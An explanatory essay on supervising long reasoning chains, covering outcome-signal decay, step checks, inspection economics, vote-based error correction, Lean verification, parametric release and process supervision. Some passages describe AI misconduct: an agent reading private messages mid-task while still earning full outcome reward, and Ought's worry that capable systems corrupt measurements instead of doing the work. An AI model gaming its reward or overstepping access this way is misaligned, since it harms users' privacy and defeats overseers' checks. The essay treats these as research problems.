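In *The Critical Horizon* (2026), the operations researcher Seyed Emadi starts with the problem of finding which of a hundred manufacturing stages caused a defect when a silicon wafer fails its final test, and treats a chain of reasoning in the same way. Emadi groups detailed states into abstract ones, which for a wafer might be "within specification", "marginal" and "defective". The abstract states of a solution describe what it has established, regardless of the wording.

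Later steps blur the difference between a good early step and a bad one. The contraction rate $\eta$ is the largest share of the difference that can survive one more step. Emadi measures differences by the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_z \frac{(P(z)-Q(z))^2}{Q(z)},$$

which is zero when two distributions are the same. Suppose that a solution is either on track or off track, and that each further step switches it from one to the other with probability $q$. Then $\eta = (1-2q)^2$. If $q$ is zero, nothing fades. If $q$ is one half, a single step erases all trace of the past. A rate of $\eta = 0.9$ corresponds to a switch about once in 39 steps.

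Let $\Delta^2$ be the divergence immediately after step $t$ between an attempt in which the step worked properly and one in which it was faulty. A value of 0.1 would fit a faulty step that goes wrong once in 11 attempts, compared with a sound one that never does. After the remaining $H-t$ steps, the divergence between the final outcomes is at most

$$\eta^{\,H-t}\,\Delta^2.$$

Telling the two cases apart takes roughly one divided by this number of outcomes, so the requirement grows exponentially with the distance from the end. With $n$ outcomes, a learner can judge steps up to a distance of about

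$$H_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}.$$

With $\eta = 0.9$, $\Delta^2 = 0.1$ and a million attempts, the numerator is $\ln(100{,}000) \approx 11.5$ and the denominator is about 0.105, so the horizon is about 110 steps. Doubling the number of attempts adds fewer than seven steps. Lowering $\eta$ to 0.7 instead reduces the horizon to 32.

These are illustrations, because the experiments did not measure $\eta$ in a real model's reasoning. Emadi tested the decay formula on artificial chains with a chosen contraction rate, where it held exactly. The example for language models uses an invented table in which a solution with a "fatal error" has a 10% chance of recovering by the next step. Real errors may be much harder to recover from, and the signal would then fade more slowly.

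### How much does a hidden step matter?

The decay that hides an early step also limits how much the step can affect the outcome. If the success rates with a sound and a faulty step are $p_0$ and $p_1$, the divergence between outcomes is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(p_0-p_1)^2}{p_1(1-p_1)}.$$

Since $p_1(1-p_1)$ is never more than ¼,

$$|p_0-p_1| \;\le\; \tfrac12\sqrt{\eta^{\,H-t}\,\Delta^2}.$$

At the horizon, $\eta^{H-t}\Delta^2$ equals $1/n$, so the difference is at most $1/(2\sqrt n)$, whatever the values of $\eta$ and $\Delta^2$. With a million attempts, this limit is 0.05 percentage points. It is also the largest possible standard error of a success rate measured over that many attempts, so the horizon is where a step's effect becomes too small to distinguish from noise.

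The combined effect of faults beyond the horizon is also small, because the bound shrinks by about 5% with each step further back. If every step beyond the horizon were faulty, and each fault had a $\Delta^2$ of no more than 0.1, together they would change success by less than one percentage point.

This removes much of the apparent conflict between the theories. Jia and colleagues want a policy whose success rate is close to the best, and such a policy does not need steps that hardly affect success. Emadi wants to identify the faulty step. This difference also helps explain why networks trained to predict eventual success often give nearly the same prediction for every early step. Emadi calls this statistically optimal given the available information, and the predictions are also nearly correct if early steps barely change the chance of success.

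In a factory, small effects may be worth finding. Emadi gives the example of a wafer process with 50 stages, $\eta = 0.85$, $\Delta^2 = 0.2$ and 10,000 test wafers, which has a horizon of about 47 stages. By the same calculation, a fault 50 stages from the end changes the share of good wafers by at most 0.4 percentage points. Whether that justifies another measurement depends on the value of the wafers.

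### Errors that later steps cannot repair

In some chains, one wrong step ruins everything after it but barely changes the overall success rate, because success is already rare. Emadi's "sequential validity" tasks are of this kind, since they require every step to be correct. A small effect on success therefore doesn't always mean that later steps will repair the error.

If each step is right with probability $p$ and no error can be repaired, the contraction rate $\eta$ equals $p$. At 90% accuracy per step, about nine attempts in a million get through 110 steps without an error. A fatal error at the start removes those nine successes, which hardly changes the overall success rate. But a step that seems unimportant for today's model can become decisive for a better one. If training raises the accuracy of the later steps to 99%, a third of attempts succeed, and the same early error lowers the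 success rate by 33 percentage points.

Coverage fails in these chains too. A policy that never erred would always reach the last step in a valid state, but only about one in 108,000 attempts in the data does. Emadi says the theorem of Jia and colleagues does not apply because this gap grows exponentially. That explanation fits chains with unrepairable errors but not the on-track, off-track example. There, the signal fades even though coverage stays good, because both states become about equally common in the data after many steps, and no policy can visit either one more than about twice as often as the data do.

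Step labels most help a learner get right answers when errors are permanent and successes are rare. A learner that sees only outcomes would need about 108,000 attempts to see one success, while a reliable step checker can locate the first error in every failed attempt. Without step labels, the developer could instead start some attempts from nearly finished solutions, where success is common, then gradually move the starting point earlier.

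### Learning from the steps themselves

The bound in *The Critical Horizon* also applies to a more limited learner than the one the paper describes. The paper defines outcome supervision as a setting where the learner sees every intermediate state and lacks only the correctness labels, but its proof concerns a test that uses only final outcomes. A learner that uses the intermediate states can do much better.

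Suppose a learner can recognize the two states of the on-track, off-track chain with $\eta = 0.9$ and 110 steps, and knows that every step follows the same rule. In a thousand attempts it sees 110,000 transitions, enough to estimate the switching rate accurately. It can then calculate that starting on track rather than off track raises the chance of success by about 0.3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 11% of that figure. Comparing outcomes directly would take more than four million attempts from each starting state to be as precise.

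Recognizing the states is the hard part. Two partial proofs may look alike even though only one contains a fatal gap. A learner that can tell them apart already has much of the information a step label would provide. If it can't, it must rely on differences in the outcomes, and Emadi's limit applies.

### When valid reasoning is the aim

If the developer wants every step to be valid, a false step is a defect even when later steps make up for it. The argument that hidden steps hardly matter doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that only the outcome matters. For example, an agent might read someone's private messages at step 5, complete its task correctly at step 115 and receive the full outcome reward. If reading the messages had no effect on success, the outcomes contain no information about it, however many attempts the agent makes.

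In ProcessBench, about half of the solutions that reached the right answer to the hardest problems contained a wrong step, which suggests that flawed reasoning behind right answers is a practical concern in mathematics. No theorem about outcomes covers these solutions, because they count as successes when only the answer is checked. A developer who needs valid reasoning therefore needs some source of information about the steps, even if the chains are short and the data is varied.

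### More rollouts

Sampling more continuations from the same point is a common alternative to labelling steps. If each pair of outcomes has correlation $\rho$, then $W$ rollouts are worth only

$$W_{\text{eff}} = \frac{W}{1+(W-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, which never exceeds $1/\rho$. With a correlation of 0.2, ten rollouts are worth 3.6 and 500 are worth 5. Five times as many independent outcomes would extend a horizon with $\eta = 0.9$ by only about 15 steps. In an experiment on GSM8K problems, Emadi found a correlation of about 0.49, and 16 rollouts were worth about 2.2.

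However, this cap doesn't apply to every use of rollouts. When a model with fixed weights samples continuations separately from one exact text, their outcomes are independent given that text, as Emadi notes in the analysis without correlation. If the true chance of success from that text is 30%, the success rate over enough rollouts will be close to 30%. Outcomes correlate across a collection of problems because some are easy and others hard, so a developer learns little about the rest by repeating the same few. Extra rollouts can therefore measure the chance of success from one partial solution as precisely as the developer's budget allows, but they can't make a negligible difference in success larger, and they are a poor substitute for new problems.

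### Where to place the checks

With a check at step $u$, the signal about an earlier step $t$ weakens over only $u-t$ steps, instead of over all the steps to the end. The hardest step to judge is therefore the one at the start of the longest unchecked stretch. If every step blurs the signal equally, spacing the checks evenly is best for that worst case. With $m$ checks in a chain of $H$ steps, the longest stretch is then $\lceil H/(m+1)\rceil$ steps. In the wafer example, one check in the middle shortens it from 50 stages to 25, well within the horizon of 47.

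Emadi compared four ways of placing three checks in a simulated 20-step chain with $\eta = 0.9$:

| Position of the checks | Longest unchecked stretch | Worst error in judging a step |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 10, 15 | 5 steps | 0.41 |
| 2, 13, 14 (random) | 11 steps | 0.69 |
| 2, 4, 6 | 14 steps | 0.77 |
| 14, 16, 18 | 14 steps | 0.77 |

When some steps blur the signal more than others, distance should depend on how much they blur it, not only on how many there are. Emadi gives each step a length of $\ln(1/\eta_t)$, which is larger for steps that blur more, and uses the fewest checks by placing each one as far along as the available data allow. In an example with 50 contacts between a company and a customer, the first 11 have $\eta = 0.6$ and the others 0.95. The single check goes at contact 16 because most of the signal is lost early.

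A check in this model measures the state of the whole solution so far, not whether one line follows from the line before. A noisy check also loses some of the signal, so unreliable checks need to be closer together.

### Adding scores or requiring every step to be right

A developer with step labels still has to turn them into a reward. Adding the labels rewards the expected number of correct steps, while multiplying them rewards the chance that every step is correct, so the two methods can favor different models. Suppose one model gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time, independently, and another gets all ten right in 60% of attempts and only seven right in the rest. Adding favors the first model, because it averages 9.0 correct steps and the second averages 8.8. Multiplying favors the second, because the first gets all ten steps right only about 35% of the time.

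Multiplying has a cost early in training, when flawless solutions are rare. If all the steps share the same independent success rate $p$, the learning signal from the product is $p^{H-1}$ times that from the sum. For 100 steps at 95%, this factor is about 0.006. Emadi proposes to begin with the sum and shift gradually toward the product as the model improves:

$$J_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,J_{\text{sum}} + \lambda\,J_{\text{product}}.$$

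In this simple case, though, both rewards increase with $p$, so the sum leads to the same best policy. They conflict only when getting more steps right in some attempts means having fewer flawless attempts, as in the ten-step example.

The evidence from real reasoning is thin. Emadi scored the steps in 50 model solutions to GSM8K problems by automatically checking whether the calculations were numerically consistent. Eight solutions had at least 80% of their steps rated correct but a wrong final answer. In six of those eight, every step passed, so multiplying the step scores instead of adding them would still have given full marks. The check could not detect mistakes in setting up the problem or extracting the final answer. These six solutions therefore illustrate a weak step checker, and at most two of the 50 illustrate a problem with adding scores.

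### Learning from complete solutions

A learner can also study correct solutions instead of grades on its own attempts. In *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) assume that one unknown rule produces each token from the text so far. The $T$-th token is the answer. The learner sees either the whole chain or only the question and answer, and must then predict answers to new questions.

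The number of examples a learner needs depends on the VC dimension of the possible rules, which is the largest number of inputs for which the rules can produce every pattern of yes and no answers. With final answers alone, the number of examples grows at most in proportion to the VC dimension times the chain length $T$, and for some sets of rules it does grow that fast. With full chains, Joshi and colleagues reduced the dependence on length to a logarithm. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, then removed it for rules with a finite VC dimension. They also showed that with final answers alone, almost any rate of growth in $T$ between none and linear can occur.

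Full chains help because the same rule produces every token, so one chain of 1,000 tokens contains 1,000 examples of the rule. If each position had its own rule, the number of chains needed would grow with length again. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) extends the comparison to learners that receive feedback after each prediction, and identifies when seeing the full chain keeps the number of mistakes from growing with length.

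The disadvantage of answers alone is thus at most linear in this setting, and it can vanish. Joshi and colleagues prove that if the number of possible rules is finite, its logarithm limits how many examples are needed, with or without the chains and whatever their length. This covers any model stored on a computer, because such a model has a finite number of possible settings. But for a model with a billion 16-bit weights, the bound is more than two trillion examples to guarantee an error rate of 1%, so it is of little practical use.

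Full chains also have a computational advantage. If a learner can efficiently fit the rule for a single token, it can efficiently learn from full chains. With answers alone, it may have enough information to identify the rule but no efficient way to find it, because it must also search for the missing steps.

These theorems are closest to the experiment in which Uesato and colleagues trained a model on human-written solutions. They do not show how useful it is to mark steps right or wrong, because a complete solution shows the learner what to write next, while a learner told only that a step is wrong must still find the correction.

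## How reliable can a long chain become when every step is checked?

A check costs money whether or not it finds an error, so a developer with a working step checker still has to decide when to use it. Deming gave manufacturers a rule for this decision in his 1986 book *Out of the Crisis*. The reliability of the checked chain then depends on what errors the checks miss and whether they keep missing the same ones.

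### Inspect everything or nothing

As SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains, Deming compared the cost of testing one part, $k_1$, with the cost of letting a defective part through, $k_2$, which includes taking the finished product apart to repair it. If a share $p$ of the parts is defective, testing a part costs $k_1$ and saves $pk_2$ on average. The manufacturer should therefore test every part if

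$$p > \frac{k_1}{k_2}$$

and test none otherwise. Testing half of the parts costs half as much and saves half as much, so it never beats the better of the two extremes.

In one of Deming's examples, a television maker paid 30 cents to test each circuit and $30 to repair a set with a bad one, so the threshold was 1%. Only 0.015% of the circuits were bad, but the company tested them all and wasted nearly $18 on every set of 60 circuits. In another example, a department store paid 25 cents to check a transaction and $500 to correct a mistake later. The threshold was 0.05% and the error rate was 0.1%, so the store was right to check every transaction.

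Suppose that checking a reasoning step costs one cent and an undetected error costs five dollars. Checking then saves money only when the error rate per step is above a threshold of 0.2%. If a model gets one step in 100 wrong, checking a 100-step solution costs $1 and prevents an average loss of $5. If it gets one step in 2,000 wrong, the checks still cost $1 but prevent an average loss of only 25 cents.

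The five dollars is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, calls the rule "logically unimpeachable" but says the main cost of an escape is often damage to a company's reputation, which is hard to price. If an escape costs $5,000, checking saves money even for a model that errs once in 400,000 steps. Deming also assumed that a defective part always makes the finished product fail its final test. Reasoning errors don't fit that assumption, because some do no harm and others get past the final check and cost far more than a repair.

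### Stable processes and imperfect checks

The rule also requires a stable process. Papadakis, who supervised inspection technology for a manufacturer, stresses that inspectors must not receive batches made while the process was out of control. An average error rate can hide such batches. If 98% of a model's steps are routine and wrong 0.05% of the time, and the other 2% are unfamiliar and wrong 5% of the time, the average error rate is 0.15%. That is below the threshold, so a developer who looked only at the average would check nothing. But checking an unfamiliar step costs one cent and saves 25 cents, so the developer should apply the rule to each kind of step separately.

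Sampling does little to filter out rare defects. In Baudin's example, a supplier has delivered three bad units in a million and now sends 1,000 units a day. With no inspection, a bad unit gets through about once every 249 days. Testing 260 units a day extends this to 332 days, and testing 760 extends it to 999. The buyer can still use a small sample to check whether the process has changed, and SPC for Excel recommends continuing to inspect enough units for that.

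Papadakis found that practice followed Deming's rule in several manufacturing cases, and that in some of them companies had to keep testing every item indefinitely. Deming warned against treating such calculations as final. In one case, the calculated workload for an inspector was 60 items a day, but better supervision and working conditions tripled that number.

Real checks also make mistakes. Let $s$ and $f$ again be the shares of wrong and good steps that the check rejects, and $r$ the cost of replacing a rejected step. When errors are rare, checking pays if

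$$p > \frac{k_1 + f r}{s\,k_2}$$

approximately. If the check catches 80% of wrong steps, rejects 10% of good ones, and each replacement costs two cents, the threshold rises from 0.2% to 0.3%.

Even a worthwhile check can leave long chains unreliable. Suppose a model gets 1% of its steps wrong and rewrites each step this check rejects until the step passes. About 0.22% of the accepted steps are still wrong. The chance of a flawless 100-step solution rises from 37% to 80%, but the chance of a flawless 1,000-step solution is only 11%.

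### Where to inspect on a line

A manufacturer who cannot afford to inspect after every stage must choose where to inspect. Lindsay and Bishop (1964), in *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort*, treated both the location and the amount of inspection as variables. Trippi (1968), in *A Computer-Based Model for Inspection Planning*, restates their finding that the cheapest plan is to inspect either everything or nothing at each possible point.

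That still leaves about a million plans for a line with 20 points. Lindsay and Bishop used dynamic programming, which builds the best plan for the whole line from the best plans for its parts. Trippi's version requires only the cost of each possible stretch between one inspection and the next, and a 20-stage line has 231 of these. An early inspection saves the cost of further work on a ruined item. Sometimes it is also the only chance to find a defect, as when a later stage puts a casing over it. These plans minimize cost, whereas Emadi's even spacing of checks makes faults easier to locate. Trippi found that a somewhat misplaced inspection point added little to the total cost, so a developer doesn't need to place the checks perfectly.

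### A million steps without an error

In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20}-1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ moves. In earlier experiments, reasoning models working alone usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks but failed almost every time with more. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, completed the 20-disk puzzle without a wrong move, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering. A short program can also solve the puzzle, but they wanted to test how reliable a language model could become.

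Each move came from a fresh call to the model. The prompt contained the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position. The model returned the next move and the new position, which went into the next prompt. Because each prompt left out the rest of the history, the prompts stayed short, and the error rate per move hardly changed as the number of disks grew.

For every move, the system collected answers until one led every other by $k$ votes. It discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format instead of repairing them.

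Giving each call several moves would make voting more expensive, because two answers agree only if all their moves agree. In Meyerson's formula, the cost per move for a given lead is proportional to $1/p^{m-1}$, where $p$ is the accuracy per move and $m$ is the number of moves per call. At 90% accuracy, 100-move calls cost about 34,000 times as much per move as single-move calls. At 99.8%, they cost only 22% more, so the main reason to use single-move calls at that accuracy is that short prompts keep the accuracy high.

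### How a lead of three votes becomes reliable

Suppose that each vote is right with probability $p$ and that all the wrong votes go to the same rival answer, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer ahead by $k$. Swapping the right and wrong votes gives a sequence that ends with the rival ahead by $k$. The original has $k$ more right votes than wrong ones, so the swapped sequence is $\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k$ times as likely. Since this ratio is the same for every such pair, it also gives the odds that the rival wins. The right answer therefore wins a step with probability

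$$P_{\text{step}} = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k},$$

and wins all $s$ steps with probability $P_{\text{step}}^{\,s}$, if errors at different steps are independent. At 99.8% accuracy per vote, the 20-disk puzzle gives these results:

| Required lead | Chance that a step goes wrong | Chance of a flawless solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 500 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 249,000 | 1.5% |
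| 3 | 1 in 124 million | 99.2% |
| 4 | 1 in 62 billion | 99.998% |

A lead of three takes only slightly more than three votes per step on average. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a lead of four would give a 98% chance of completing a billion steps. Less accurate models need a larger lead and many more votes. For a 95% chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle, a model with 90% accuracy needs a lead of eight and about ten votes per step, while one with 60% accuracy needs a lead of 42 and about 210 votes per step.

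Meyerson and colleagues estimated the error rate on a sample of moves and calculated that they needed a lead of three for a 95% chance of success.

### Wald's sequential test

The voting rule comes from the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War so that inspectors could reach a decision about munitions with fewer tests. The inspector updates the odds between two hypotheses after each item and stops when the odds reach a set limit, so the sample size is not fixed in advance.

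When there are two competing answers, each vote multiplies the odds in favor of its answer by $p/(1-p)$, which is 499 at 99.8% accuracy. Opposing votes cancel, so the odds depend only on how many votes one answer leads by. If the two answers start out equally likely, a lead of three votes puts the odds at $499^3$, or about 124 million to one.

Wald's test needs fewer observations on average than any other test with the same error rates. For example, taking the majority of five votes gets about one step in 12.5 million wrong. That is ten times the error rate of voting until one answer leads by three, even though the five-vote rule uses two more votes on most steps.

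### What the million-step result assumes

The researchers supplied both the steps and the strategy, so the model only had to carry out the plan. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model had to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it had to make the only legal move with another disk. In early experiments with multiplication, Meyerson's team had model calls divide each problem into parts and vote on how to do so. This system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and reached the 95% target with six-digit numbers.

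Voting also needs answers that are easy to compare. Meyerson and colleagues counted two votes as the same only if they matched exactly, but two sound steps in a proof may share few words.

The right answer must also be the most likely one at every step. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which proposes a similar voting system, assumes that the model errs less than half the time and that different random seeds make its errors independent. As with rollouts, errors are independent across repeated answers to one prompt but not across prompts of unequal difficulty. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) shows that, with enough votes, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the right answer is the most common one. More votes lower accuracy on questions where the most common answer is wrong.

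### A few bad steps

A few difficult steps can make a million-step chain fail. Suppose that at each of ten steps in the puzzle, many votes go to the same wrong answer, and that votes on all the other steps are right 99.8% of the time.

| Share of votes for the wrong answer on the ten steps | Flawless with a lead of 3 | With a lead of 10 | With a lead of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97.8% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
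| 30% | 46% | 99.8% | Nearly 100% |
| 45% | 1.3% | 28% | 98% |
| 60% | Nearly 0% | Nearly 0% | Nearly 0% |

In the last row, no lead is large enough. Yet the ten difficult steps raise the average error rate by less than 0.001 percentage points, too little for a developer to notice. Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves and found none that it got wrong both times. This is good evidence that most errors were independent, but a sample of that size would miss all ten difficult steps about 91% of the time.

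An ambiguous instruction can mislead all the voters at once. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models this as a shared failure that raises every voter's error rate in some cases. Suppose nine voters each err 5% of the time in ordinary cases, but 80% of the time in the 1% of cases with a shared failure. A single voter is wrong in 5.8% of all cases and the majority of nine in about 1%, and adding more voters does not lower that 1%. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves in a related model that any positive correlation leaves some error that more voters cannot remove.

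Discarding long or badly formatted answers helped Meyerson's team mostly by reducing correlated errors. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about one in 1,000 for shorter ones, but they were too rare to affect the average much. If errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on only one or two moves. The team counted many more such moves when the system allowed long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, and far fewer when it discarded both. In one long answer, the model treated a disk underneath the smallest one as free to move, counted three legal moves instead of one, and reasoned in circles until it ran out of space.

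The hardest move was number 10,241, which took 18 votes. In the wrong answers printed in the paper, the model mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one and moved disk 13 onto a peg whose top disk was number 2. These answers contained the same illegal move, but the system counted them separately because they recorded the new position differently. If it had compared only the moves, it would have counted their votes together. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) proves that merging wrong answers in this way can never help the right answer win.

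Rewording the prompt, as Meyerson and colleagues suggest, might keep the votes from agreeing on such errors. A short program that enforced the puzzle's rules would have rejected the illegal move however many votes it had. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) contrasts Meyerson's voting, which it describes as random redundancy, with a deterministic check.

### Proofs that a computer checks

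In mathematics, a program can check every step of a proof deterministically. People or models write definitions, theorems and proofs in a programming language called Lean. Lean turns each proof into elementary inferences, and a small core program called the kernel checks that they follow from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. A model can get an invalid inference accepted only if the kernel has a bug.

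If the kernel is sound, an accepted proof contains no invalid inferences, however long it is and however correlated the model's mistakes are. Checking a formal proof usually takes little beyond computing time, so Deming's threshold is close to zero and every step is worth checking. Most of the work is in writing the proof in a form that Lean can read.

Lean's guarantee covers the formal statement, which may differ from what the mathematician meant. Fermat's last theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy $x^n+y^n=z^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so someone who writes "natural numbers" and forgets to exclude zero has stated something false, because $0^3+1^3=1^3$. If a model submitted that equation as a refutation, Lean would correctly accept it, even though it doesn't refute Fermat's theorem.

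### The right proof of the wrong theorem

On October 18, 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge posed in 1991. Roughly, the conjecture is that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time. A Lean version of the proof was ready the next day, and OpenAI released both versions with *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

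Leaving out the technical conditions, the conjecture has the form

$$\exists C\;\; \forall f:\quad \lVert u_f\rVert \le C\,\lVert f\rVert,$$

where $f$ is the wave at the start, $u_f$ is the wave over a period of time, and the double bars stand for particular ways of measuring their size. A single constant $C$ must work for every starting wave. Now suppose, as an invented example, that someone formalizing the conjecture reversed the order and wrote "for every $f$ there is a $C$". The statement would become almost trivial, because whenever both sizes are finite and the starting wave is not zero, some $C$ is large enough. A model could prove it in a few lines. Lean would accept the proof, which would reveal nothing about how waves focus.

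A mathematician therefore has to confirm that the formal statement and its definitions express local smoothing, but need not check the proof line by line. Understanding why the proof works is a separate task. OpenAI calls its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organize groups to study them.

Reading the formal statements takes longer when many results arrive at once. OpenAI released work on 372 open problems on October 6, and 42% of it came with complete Lean proofs. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that four days later, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

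A paper can also make claims that its checked theorem doesn't cover. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) describes six OpenAI papers about spaces that have the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. Lean accepted a proof that one such space exists, which is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The papers also state that there are infinitely many such spaces, which goes beyond the theorem Lean checked.

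A misstated theorem acts like a correlated error, because the whole proof depends on it and rerunning the checker will not reveal it. If one formal statement in 100 is wrong, an accepted proof establishes the intended theorem only about 99% of the time, regardless of the proof's length.

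## What can be supervised when the outcome cannot be checked?

Testing a vial of medicine for sterility destroys the vial. Regulators allow some makers of sterile drugs to release a batch without testing any of it for sterility. Their conditions for allowing this are a useful standard for supervising a model's reasoning steps when nobody can check its answer, such as a forecast about the 2050s.

### What a sterility test can detect

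In a typical sterility test, a laboratory takes 20 units from a batch, puts their contents in a nutrient medium and waits to see if anything grows. If a share $d$ of the batch is contaminated, the batch passes with probability $(1-d)^{20}$.

| Contaminated share of the batch | Chance that the batch passes |
|---|---|
| 10% | 12% |
| 1% | 82% |
| 0.1% | 98% |
| One in a million | 99.998% |

The last row is the target for drugs that manufacturers sterilize in their final containers. A batch with 1% contamination has ten thousand times the target rate and still passes about four times out of five. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that a batch meets the target would take about three million units without any growth, and the test would destroy them all. Even a test that large could miss contamination, because some microorganisms don't grow under the test conditions, as BioPharm International's *Addressing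 Limitations of Sterility Testing* (2022) points out.

Sometimes the result also comes too late. Certain radioactive drugs for medical scans decay so quickly that makers may release them before the sterility test is complete, an exception mentioned in the FDA's *Submission of Documentation in Applications for Parametric Release* (2010).

### Releasing a batch on its records

Under parametric release, a manufacturer releases a batch if the records show that the sterilizer stayed within validated limits for conditions such as temperature, pressure and time. The FDA has accepted this since 1985 for drugs sterilized by moist heat in their final containers. Each load must also contain a monitor, such as a chemical strip or a sample of spores, to show that the load went through the cycle. If the records don't show that the limits were met, the manufacturer cannot release the batch, even if it passes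 a sterility test. The European Commission's *Annex 17* (2018) has the same rule and also requires two independent checks of the sterilization record.

Records can give more assurance than a test because heat kills spores at a predictable rate. If a vial starts with $N_0$ spores and every $D$ minutes of heat kills 90% of those still alive, the average number left after $t$ minutes is

$$N(t) = N_0 \cdot 10^{-t/D}.$$

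Suppose each vial starts with 100 spores and $D$, the time needed to kill 90% of them, is one minute at 121°C. After eight minutes, about one vial in a million still contains a living spore. If one corner of the sterilizer is three degrees colder, $D$ doubles for typical spores, and the same eight minutes leave about one vial in a hundred contaminated there. A sterility test of 20 vials from that corner would still pass 82% of the time, but a thermometer there would show the problem immediately.

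Before dropping the sterility test, the manufacturer has to show that the readings predict sterility. The FDA's *Guidance for Industry for the Submission Documentation for Sterilization Process Validation* (1994) describes what this involves. The manufacturer measures how heat spreads through the smallest and largest loads, and reports at least three successful cycles in a row. It then places heat-resistant test organisms at the sites hardest to sterilize and runs the shortest cycle it intends to allow. It may also have to compare their resistance with that of the organisms in the product. Experiments measure how quickly spores die while enough survive to detect, and the formula is used to extrapolate from there to the rate of one in a million, which nobody observes directly.

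The European rules allow parametric release only for products that manufacturers sterilize in their final containers with heat or radiation. Heat would destroy many biological drugs, so their makers filter the drug and fill sterile containers under sterile conditions. Any contamination that enters after the filter stays in the product. *Sterility Assurance Across-Sectors* notes that the usual measure of sterility is defined only for items that have just gone through sterilization, so it doesn't apply to this kind of filling. A chain of reasoning is more like this filling process than like sterilization in the final container, because errors can enter at every step and no final step reliably removes them.

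### Welds and other special processes

Welding poses a similar problem, since the surest way to measure a weld's strength is to break it. NRC's *Control of special processes*, a US nuclear safety rule, requires that welding and heat treatment be done by qualified people using qualified procedures. To qualify a welding procedure, a manufacturer typically makes sample welds with it and bends or pulls them until they fail. The rule also covers nondestructive testing, so an inspector who X-rays welds must be qualified too. Similarly, a developer should validate a step checker before relying on it.

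The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) required medical device manufacturers to validate any process whose results later inspection and testing could not fully verify. A new rule replaced it on February 2, 2026, according to the FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation Frequently Asked Questions*. The new rule requires validation under much the same condition. An FDA official explained that manufacturers must validate a process when they can't fully test its output without destroying or using it, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

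### Ought's case for supervising process

In 2022 the research organization Ought argued that developers should build AI systems around supervised reasoning steps instead of optimizing them for results. Its first reason is that some important tasks have no timely outcome. A developer can quickly learn whether a video kept people watching, but not whether a forecast of a vaccine's effects over several decades was right. Policy advice and some kinds of research have the same problem. If models can learn only from outcomes, they will become good at persuasion and other tasks with fast feedback long before they become good at tasks with slow feedback.

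Its second reason is that outcome measures encourage gaming. Developers can't write down everything they want, so they reward results that seem good. A sufficiently capable system may find it easier to corrupt the measurement than to do the work.

Ought's alternative also assumes that developers can divide a long task into short parts that each make sense on their own, and that people can tell whether each part is done well without waiting for the result. For a question about iron supplements, for example, the parts might be to search for studies, discard those that are biased or irrelevant, and combine the rest.

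The last premise is the weakest. Ought supports it with cases where people trust a result because of the reasoning behind it. Astronomers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because it followed a well-understood plan and consisted of well-understood modules, and archaeologists trust the date of a stone tool because they know how to date the sediment around it. But engineers understand modules partly because they have tested them, and archaeologists can compare one dating method with another. In both cases, people learned from earlier outcomes which steps work. Forecasters have few such outcomes to learn from when they predict events decades away.

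Experts can also reject a good step. In 2016, top players thought Move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo was a blunder, but it proved brilliant. Even in mathematics, where a step's validity doesn't depend on later events, the experts who built ProcessBench could not agree on many of the solutions they discarded.

A judge could approve every step of a forecast as plausible even though the forecast is probably wrong. If it depends on five events in a row, each with an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all five happen is only 33%. A proof doesn't have this problem, because its conclusion follows if every step is valid. Faults can also lie outside the steps. In the iron example, a model might find and assess every published study correctly and still overstate the benefit, because researchers never published the trials that found no benefit.

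The premise may still hold in some cases. Judging a plan is often easier than making one, and a judge's random mistakes partly cancel out over many training examples. The premise is most plausible where people have seen many similar steps succeed and fail, or where a step's correctness doesn't depend on future events.

### Rewarding foresight instead of results

One way to act on Ought's argument is to reward each action for how promising it looks when the model takes it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call their version "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the action at step $i$ to maximize the first expression below, and MONA trains it to maximize the second:

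$$r_i + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i} r_j\Big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad r_i + a_i.$$

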